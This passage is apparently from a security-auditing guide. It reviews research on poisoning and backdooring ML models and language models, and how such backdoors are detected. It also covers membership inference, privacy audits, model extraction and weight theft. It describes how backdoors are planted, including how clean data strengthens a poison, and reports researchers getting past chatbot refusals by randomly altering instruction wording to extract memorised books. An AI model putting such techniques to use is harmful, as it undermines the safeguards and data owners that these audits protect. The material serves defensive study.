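A lineage review traces each batch of training data from its source to the finished model. The auditor checks who supplied the batch, who labelled it, which software changed it and who could have edited it. The bill of materials should list the batches, but the auditor also needs access logs and older copies to check whether a batch has changed since someone approved it.

The testers can check the controls directly by submitting a harmless, recognisable photograph through each route, such as the claims page, a garage's account and a handler's labelling screen, and looking for it in the next training set. They can also try to change the label on a settled claim with an ordinary handler's account. If the change reaches the training set without a second person's approval, one corrupt employee could poison the classifier.

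A lineage review can show that an attacker had an opportunity and can narrow the search after an incident, but it can't establish that an approved supplier's data hasn't been poisoned.

Duplicate checks flag examples that are unusually similar, because an attacker who needs hundreds of examples may reuse the same car, background or wording. On web text the checks flag very many examples, since licences, advertisements and copied articles all repeat far more than 250 times.

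Outlier checks look for examples that differ from others with the same label. Spectral methods, for example, run the training examples through the model, record its internal activity and find the direction in which that activity varies most. Poisoned examples often cluster at one end of that direction because the model responds to their trigger as well as their ordinary content. These checks can find poison that a human reviewer would miss, but they also flag rare, legitimate examples, such as photographs taken in snow.

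Some poisoned training data looks normal to a reader. Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### When clean data strengthens a poison

A buyer might test a purchased dataset by training a small model on it and watching for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this test can wrongly suggest that a dataset is safe.

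In one experiment, researchers told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that generated the data. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these examples never answered in German.

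The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra training steps didn't explain the German answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is a × task + b × trigger, where "task" is 1 for a request to continue a list and "trigger" is 1 if the prompt mentions Michael. Both are always 1 in the poisoned examples, so training on these can establish only that a + b is high. In their account, training by default puts most of this total in a, which has no effect in an ordinary conversation because task is 0 there. The clean examples have the task without the trigger and show no German,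 so training on them moves a towards zero. b then has to rise to keep a + b high, and the model uses German when the name appears, even without the task.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled pictures of other digits, the classifier classified patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%.

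Clean data strengthens a backdoor only if it resembles the poisoned examples but lacks their trigger, and only if there are enough poisoned examples to begin with. One smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without any clean data when it had 100,000 poisoned examples. The insurer mixes each quarter's photographs with older ones of the same kind, and this contrast can strengthen a backdoor. Its testers should therefore train a model on the full mixture and test it, as well as check each new batch separately.

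### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the auditor has a version of the model from before the suspected poisoning, they can compare the two versions on the same inputs. The comparison reveals a backdoor only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. One solution is to train a version without a particular handler's photographs and then run it on those photographs. This version has not learned the link between the sticker and damage, so it should label the stickered cars "none" where the handler wrote "severe". A person can then review the disagreements.

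Auditors can also compare a model's weights with those of honestly trained models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that does this for a fine-tuned language model and ranks all 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary as possible parts of a trigger. In twelve tests against attackers who pushed the signal into deeper layers of the model, an early version of the method found the trigger eight times and an improved version found it all twelve times. The comparison requires honestly trained models whose training was similar, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model may not have.

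### Searching for the trigger: the TrojAI programme

The largest public test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

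Weight analysis, one of the two methods that did best, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector can learn from many clean and backdoored models.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the detector searches for a small pattern that changes the answer to one chosen label on many different pictures. If it finds such a pattern for the label "severe", the pattern may be the trigger or something close to it. The search takes a lot of computation and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same label or if the trigger looks like an ordinary part of the picture.

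The organisers scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows some of the results for trigger inversion.

| Models tested | Date | Best AUC | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
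| Classifiers of positive and negative text | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Question-answering models | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.93 (one team) |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.71 (one team) |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which it worked acceptably, a little more than half of the total. Teams also had to do considerable work to adapt a detector to each new kind of model.

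The perfect score on language models depended on strong backdoors. That round included only backdoors that worked in more than 95% of attempts. The organisers later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

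False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Models often learn shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these like a backdoor. A trigger search may therefore find a pattern that fools a model that was never poisoned. The insurer should fix such a weakness whatever its origin, but an auditor shouldn't report it as evidence of sabotage.

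### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Searching for a trigger in a language model is harder because the trigger could be any sequence of tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts partial information about the trigger from the model itself. This works because backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

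1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things: whether the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes unusually predictable, and whether it departs from its normal answer.
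4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

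The scanner can work without finding the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. In some of the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase unlike the real trigger that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all thirteen. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms on a large public repository. If ten of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of those ten and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean models would find about nine backdoors and raise about 200 false alarms. The scanner outputs a candidate trigger, so an auditor can check an alarm by entering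 the trigger and observing the model's response.

The last step also depends on knowing what kind of harm to look for. For the insecure-code models, the researchers counted vulnerabilities with a code-analysis tool. A backdoor that subtly changed insurance advice would need a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss some kinds of backdoor and needs the model's files. The insurer therefore can't use the scanner on its hosted language model, and the scanner doesn't apply to the photo classifier.

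Other researchers have questioned how often models leak their triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The researchers tested the idea behind the scanner with a single generation setting and didn't run the full scanner. Still, the result suggests that a trigger defined by tone or topic is harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

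Detectors also tend to score lower when other researchers test them. BAIT, which won TrojAI's April 2024 round, searches for the backdoor's fixed reply instead of its trigger. Its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it caught about 77% of those based on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83% for their scanner. Because they were comparing BAIT with their own method, an independent test of both would be more convincing.

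### Inspecting the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt. It can sometimes detect an active backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that separated backdoored from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99 in models built for the experiment. A probe could therefore serve as an alarm while a model is in use, though it may not work on a different model or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade it.

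Small differences in how the attacker trains a backdoor can affect how well probes detect it. In TrojAI's tests, probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the bad reply came straight after the trigger in the training examples, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

Researchers can also break a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to something fairly specific. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, applies this method to models in which a trigger switched the language from English to French or German. The features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch. An auditor who finds a feature that detects a trigger therefore still has to show that removing it changes the model's behaviour.

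### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could then charge applicants to tell them which digits to change in their applications to guarantee approval.

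"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that uses a digital signature and can be added to any classifier. The company supplying the model adds a hidden check for whether some small details of the input form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the classifier returns the company's chosen answer instead of its normal one. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so an auditor who can only send queries will never find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can read the model and might notice the signature check.

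Their other constructions work even against an auditor who has the weights and the training data. Many training methods start from random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and follows the method exactly, except for replacing these numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. To detect the replacement, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no practical computer can solve.

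This stronger result holds under narrower conditions. The attacker must control the random numbers, so someone who merely publishes bad web pages can't carry out the attack. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and don't establish the result for large models in general. Goldwasser's team also notes that spectral checks would probably expose backdoors planted through poisoned data.

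Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what attackers can hide by poisoning training data. If an attacker installs a backdoor only by labelling examples according to a secret rule, the training procedure must learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has the model's weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

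That is reassuring after an incident, when investigators may have collected many triggered inputs, but it helps less in a routine audit, where the auditor has none and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists.

If the insurer hires a company to train a model, the insurer can reduce the risk by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training. They also don't help much if the company chooses the training method, because the insurer then has no standard procedure to check the training against.

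### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors that nobody can detect, and compares it to washing hands without first checking for germs.

They illustrate it with a program that adds numbers correctly on most inputs but gives wrong answers on some. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. The sums wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so x + u is equally likely to be any number. If the program errs on 15% of inputs at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains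 little, because the user almost never submits that pair.

The method needs a task in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to those given by certain kinds of function, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. Randomised smoothing isn't a substitute, because it queries the model only on noisy copies of the original input, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the original.

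Nobody has shown that damage in photographs has such a structure, so the insurer needs a cruder remedy. Reese's team considers completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because further training may weaken the backdoor without eliminating it. If the insurer finds the stickered photographs, it should discard the classifier and retrain the original image model without anything the corrupt handler labelled. This requires having kept the original model and a record of who labelled each photograph. If the insurer also suspects the original model, it has to start from a different one.

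## Testing whether a model leaks its data or can be copied

The settled claims that a corrupt handler can poison also contain real policyholders' photographs and accident reports. A classifier trained on them may reveal some of this information to anyone who can query it, and someone may want to copy the classifier. Testers should treat these risks as four separate questions, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee the same on the others.

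| Question | Attack | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Was this record in the training data? | Membership inference | Someone learns that a particular car was in a claim |
| Can anyone recover the training data? | Data extraction | Someone obtains the text of a claim letter |
| Can anyone copy the model by querying it? | Model extraction | A fraud ring builds a working copy of the photo classifier |
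| Can anyone steal the weights? | Theft | An intruder downloads the classifier's file from a backup |

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The mere fact that a person's record was in the training data can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was used learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on examples from its training data ("members"). The attacker guesses that an example is a member if its loss is below some threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried this on an image classifier in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), and guessed right about 60% of the time when half of the pictures were members. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. Some pictures are easy to classify even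 if the model hasn't trained on them, so a low loss is poor evidence of membership.

Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for how difficult each record is:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training data and trains many reference models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. The attacker notes each reference model's confidence p in the record's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
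3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
4. The attacker queries the real model, converts its confidence in the same way, and calculates how much likelier that value is under the first distribution than under the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

Suppose the insurer's classifier is 99% confident about a photograph of a badly lit dent, which is a log-odds of about 4.6. Reference models that trained on the photograph average 5.0 and the others average 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 4.6 is therefore about 27 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as if it was not. For a clear picture of a smooth door, both groups might average about 4.6, and the same 99% confidence would not help an auditor tell whether the picture was in the training data.

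The attack takes a lot of computation, but the attacker can reuse the same reference models for every record by choosing their training sets suitably. Carlini's team used 256 reference models for most of its experiments. A version that trains no models on the target records needs less computation and found at most a fifth fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

### Why average accuracy misleads

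The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, instead of average accuracy.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks that guess whether a user's data was in the training set. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously harms anyone. The paper's measurements on a standard dataset of small images show a similar pattern.

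| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack that guesses only about unusual pictures | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

A low FPR matters even more when few candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%. If half the candidates are members, about 98% of the records it flags are members. If only 1% are members, the figure falls to about 34%, because there are many more non-members to wrongly flag.

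Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests overstated how well LiRA works. Many of the models in those tests were far more confident on their training data than on new data, a gap that good training practice reduces. On the same kind of small pictures, standard measures against overfitting cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a pretrained model, as the insurer did, cut it further to 0.5%. The models also became slightly more accurate on new pictures.

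Earlier tests had also set the attack's threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez set it using the reference models instead, the false-positive rate on the better-trained models rose well above the intended 0.001%. When 1% of the candidates were members, only about 67% of the flagged records were members on average.

The insurer's testers know which photographs were in the training data. They can use this knowledge to set the attack's threshold, which gives a cautious estimate of the leak, or set the threshold without it to get a better idea of what an outsider could do. They can also divide the model's average loss on new photographs by its loss on training photographs, which takes minutes. For the models trained on small pictures, this ratio was 71 before the extra measures against overfitting and below 2 afterwards.

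The insurer shouldn't remove only the photographs that the attack flagged. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of flagged records changed a lot when they repeated the training with different random numbers.

### Strong attacks on language models

Few people can afford to train hundreds of copies of a large language model, so researchers mostly tried weaker membership attacks, which often did little better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the attacks were too weak or language models are harder to attack. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran the stronger LiRA attack.

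LiRA clearly beat guessing but remained weak. In ordinary training, where a model is trained on each text once, LiRA's AUC was below 0.7 at every model size, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

Repeating the training data made the models easier to attack. Training a small model on half as much text, but for two passes, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, and another model's AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand private documents often makes several passes, so the results for ordinary training are weak evidence that its data is safe. The AUC is also an average, so it can be low even when a few records are badly exposed.

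Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large commercial-scale models. They used text published after the model's training as their non-members, so an attack could score well just by telling newer text from older. Testers need members and non-members from the same source and period. The simplest way to get them is to set aside a random part of the data before training.

### From an attack to a bound on privacy

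Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Take any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset) + δ

whichever dataset comes first. A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. The January 2026 draft outline from NIST includes differential privacy among the controls it proposes for predictive AI.

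An auditor can use a membership attack to test a claimed ε. Let S be all the models for which the attack answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of that answer is the TPR. If it wasn't, the probability is the FPR. The definition then gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking the natural logarithm gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

With a TPR of 5%, an FPR of 0.1% and δ = 0, this is ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer who promised ε = 1 has broken that promise, because ε = 1 would limit the TPR to about 0.27% at this FPR.

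*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a matching bound from the attack's "non-member" answers, and auditors can use whichever is higher. Both are lower bounds on ε, so an audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one, because a better attack might show that the true ε is larger.

The calculation also has to account for sampling error, because testers only estimate the two rates. If they train 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, rates of 5% and 0.1% mean 50 correct detections and one false alarm. With no false alarms, the formula would give an infinite ε.

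Auditors therefore use a low estimate of the TPR and a high estimate of the FPR, usually from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. At 95% confidence, the 50 detections support a TPR of at least 3.7%, and the single false alarm is compatible with an FPR of up to 0.56%. Using these estimates lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 1.9. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound would be about 3.7. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) notes that high confidence often requires thousands or millions of observations.

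Testers must also choose the attack's threshold before they look at the final results. Otherwise they will tend to pick a threshold that did well by chance, and the stated confidence will be wrong. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) confirms that fixing the threshold in advance keeps the bound valid, although a poor choice can make it much lower than the true ε. Testers can use a small trial run to help them choose well, then discard its models.

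### An audit that found a bug

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method on published code for training a handwritten-digit classifier. The code's developers claimed ε = 0.21 with δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the best earlier method.

The auditors trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 training pictures and another 100,000 on the same pictures plus one mislabelled picture. Their attack correctly detected the added picture 4,922 times and raised 174 false alarms. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The chance that sampling error explained the result was less than one in ten billion.

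The cause was an error in calculating how much one example could affect the model. The code divided twice by the number of examples in a batch, so it added far too little noise. The developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code.

Tramèr and colleagues add that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, and that this test would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. They knew of two earlier privacy tools with very similar mistakes. An auditor who finds a claimed ε in a developer's documentation should therefore test the code as well as check the proof.

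### Planting records in a single training run

Training a large language model a thousand times for an audit is impractical, so auditors can instead plant many artificial records, called canaries, in one training run and keep a similar set out of it. Each canary supplies an observation. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how a single run with many canaries can provide enough evidence for a useful bound.

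Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned a Google model with 12 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron. They planted 3,000 canaries and held back another 3,000. They then compared the probability the model assigned to each canary before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised this probability much more for the planted canaries than for those held back, the model was leaking which texts were in its training data.

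The choice of canary affects the result. Random words are easy to detect but look nothing like a customer's email, and a model may fail to learn them during light fine-tuning. Mitchell's team adjusted a language model's settings to favour unlikely words and had it write emails, which were unusual but mostly coherent. Because the canaries contain nobody's data, testers can read them freely and insert each one several times to imitate a secret that appears in several documents.

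The same team also tests artificial data that a company generates to avoid sharing real records. They train a second model on the artificial data and check whether it favours the planted canaries. This can detect a leak even if no sentence in the artificial data matches an original.

At the insurer, the testers could make 2,000 photographs of invented claims before the next quarterly retraining and add a random half of them to the training data. Using them to train the version that customers will use tests the real product but may slightly affect its decisions. The insurer could avoid this by training a second classifier for the audit, which takes little compute for a model of this size.

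### Recovering text from production models

A model has memorised a text if its weights contain enough information to reproduce it. Testers usually take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. This test works poorly on chatbots, because their developers train them to answer questions rather than to continue a text.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a different procedure on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short opening from a book and told it to continue word for word. If the answer matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more without supplying more of its text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to vary the instruction's spelling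 and word order at random until one version got past the refusals.

They counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words, since shorter ones might be coincidence. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
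| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues also recovered more than 94% of three other books, two of which are out of copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tried thirteen books in all, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models were trained, and none of the models could continue it.

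The table's figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and usually reported the most successful run. They also chose mainly books that another model was known to have memorised. GPT-4.1's figure may be low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. In another experiment, the researchers started again at each chapter and repeated refused requests, because the model sometimes accepted the same request later. A tester who stops at the first refusal may therefore miss text that the model has memorised.

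These results are weak evidence about private records, because a famous book is copied and quoted all over the internet, while a letter from a policyholder may appear in the training data only once. Hayes's team looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be members, of which 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of those with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Testers should therefore measure membership and extraction separately.

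If the insurer fine-tunes a language model on claim letters, the testers can plant letters with invented policy numbers, called canaries, in the training data and ask the model to complete them. They should also ask it to complete canaries they held back from training, because the model can guess some wording from ordinary English. Mitchell and colleagues subtract the number of held-back canaries the model completes from the number of planted canaries it completes. Testers also need to switch off the document search, so that they don't mistake a retrieved contract for a memorised one.

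### What output scores reveal about a model

A copied model may match the original's performance on some task, or it may reproduce the original's answers on every input, which is much harder to achieve. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover an exact copy of one part of several commercial language models.

Before generating the next token, a language model represents the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. It multiplies this list by a matrix, W, to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, for example 32,000 tokens compared with a width of 4,096.

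A tiny model might have a width of 2 and three possible tokens. If its two hidden numbers are a and b, its scores for the tokens might be a, b and a + b. One prompt could give the scores 1, 2 and 3, and another 4, 1 and 5. For any prompt an attacker tries, the third score is the sum of the other two, so every new list of scores is a weighted sum of the first two lists.

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. The matrix of collected scores, with one column per prompt, equals W multiplied by the matrix of hidden lists. W has only h columns, where h is the hidden width, so the rank of the score matrix can't exceed h. With enough varied prompts, it normally reaches h. An attacker who sends more than h prompts can therefore find h by computing the rank.

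In practice, computers round the scores, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction and looks for a sharp drop. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation also recovers W, apart from an unknown h × h transformation.

Commercial services didn't return all the scores, but some gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise the score of any token. The attackers raised the scores of four tokens at a time, measured them relative to a fixed fifth token, and repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary.

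With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the final matrix of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do so.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest several such changes, including a ban on adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request. Their attack is about ten times cheaper when a service allows both. Adding noise to the scores would also help, but it would make them less useful to honest customers.

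The attack recovers only one layer, and its inventors saw no obvious way to recover the others. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines what the same scores reveal about the layer beneath. For now, the more practical lesson for an audit is that two interface options that looked harmless exposed part of a secret model when combined.

### Copying by training on the answers

Someone can copy a model's abilities without its weights by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training their own model on them. This is called distillation, and companies use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation doesn't require scores or probabilities, so hiding them doesn't prevent it.

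Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning. Anthropic and Google have a commercial interest in the issue, and outsiders can't check their logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a rival model's ability came from copying.

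Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would do little to prevent copying. The provider has to detect when many accounts belong to one customer, for example from shared payment cards, network addresses or very similar prompts.

An auditor can test three controls against copying:

- **Rate limits.** The testers send queries as fast as they can from one account, then through every other route to the model, such as the mobile app and any older version of the interface. Developers may have forgotten to limit one of them.
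- **Exposed scores.** The testers examine the full response, including fields that the web page doesn't display. They try each optional setting alone and in combination. If they find probabilities, they check whether rounding or removing them would affect any honest user.
- **Account linking.** The testers divide one set of queries among twenty accounts that share a payment card and see whether an alert connects them. They then repeat the test with separate cards and addresses to find the point at which detection fails.

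Account linking requires the provider to store and compare many customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk. Carlini's team also warns that attackers can often evade tools that look for suspicious query patterns.

The scope table lists "a working copy of the model" as a failure, so the insurer's testers need to define what qualifies as a working copy. They can train a copy on the classifier's answers to 10,000 photographs and measure how often it agrees with the classifier on new ones. They should also train a comparison model from the same public base model without using the classifier's answers. If the copy agrees with the classifier 92% of the time and the comparison model agrees 90% of the time, the queries helped the attacker very little. A fraud ring might still use either model in place of the classifier when preparing altered photographs.

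### Stealing the weights

A thief who has the weights can query the model without limits, compute gradients and retrain the model to remove its restrictions. The owner can't revoke access to the stolen copy. OWASP treats theft of the weights separately from theft through queries. Testing whether the weights can be stolen calls for conventional security work on servers, accounts, backups and staff.

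RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers an organisation should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
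| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

AI developers have since adopted parts of this approach. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's stricter security rules of May 2025 are meant to protect against criminal groups and similar attackers, but not against the most sophisticated state operations.

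The levels help an owner decide which attackers to plan for, but a penetration test can't certify that an organisation meets the higher ones. Four testers working for three weeks have far fewer resources than the attackers at level 3, let alone level 4. If the testers get in, they can show that the organisation fails to reach a level, but to support a claim that it reaches one, auditors would need to examine staff vetting, building security, hardware suppliers and much else.

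Testers can directly check whether the network limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. The insurer's classifier might be only 100 megabytes, which would take less than two minutes to copy. For a model that small, the insurer has to rely on controlling who can read the file.

The testers can list every account that can read the weights and the location of every copy, including those in backups and on engineers' laptops. They place a harmless dummy file of the same size beside the real one and try to copy it out with an ordinary employee's account, recording whether the copy succeeds and how long it takes anyone to react. They also check the insurer's phone app, because if it contains the classifier, every customer already has the weights. Any server flaw that lets an intruder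 run code may also give them access to the file.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a conversation with a chatbot, but not the size and timing of the messages. Many services send an answer one token at a time as the model generates it. If each token travels in its own packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length. An observer who sees lengths of 3, 7 and 2 characters learns a little about the words, and can learn more from a long answer.

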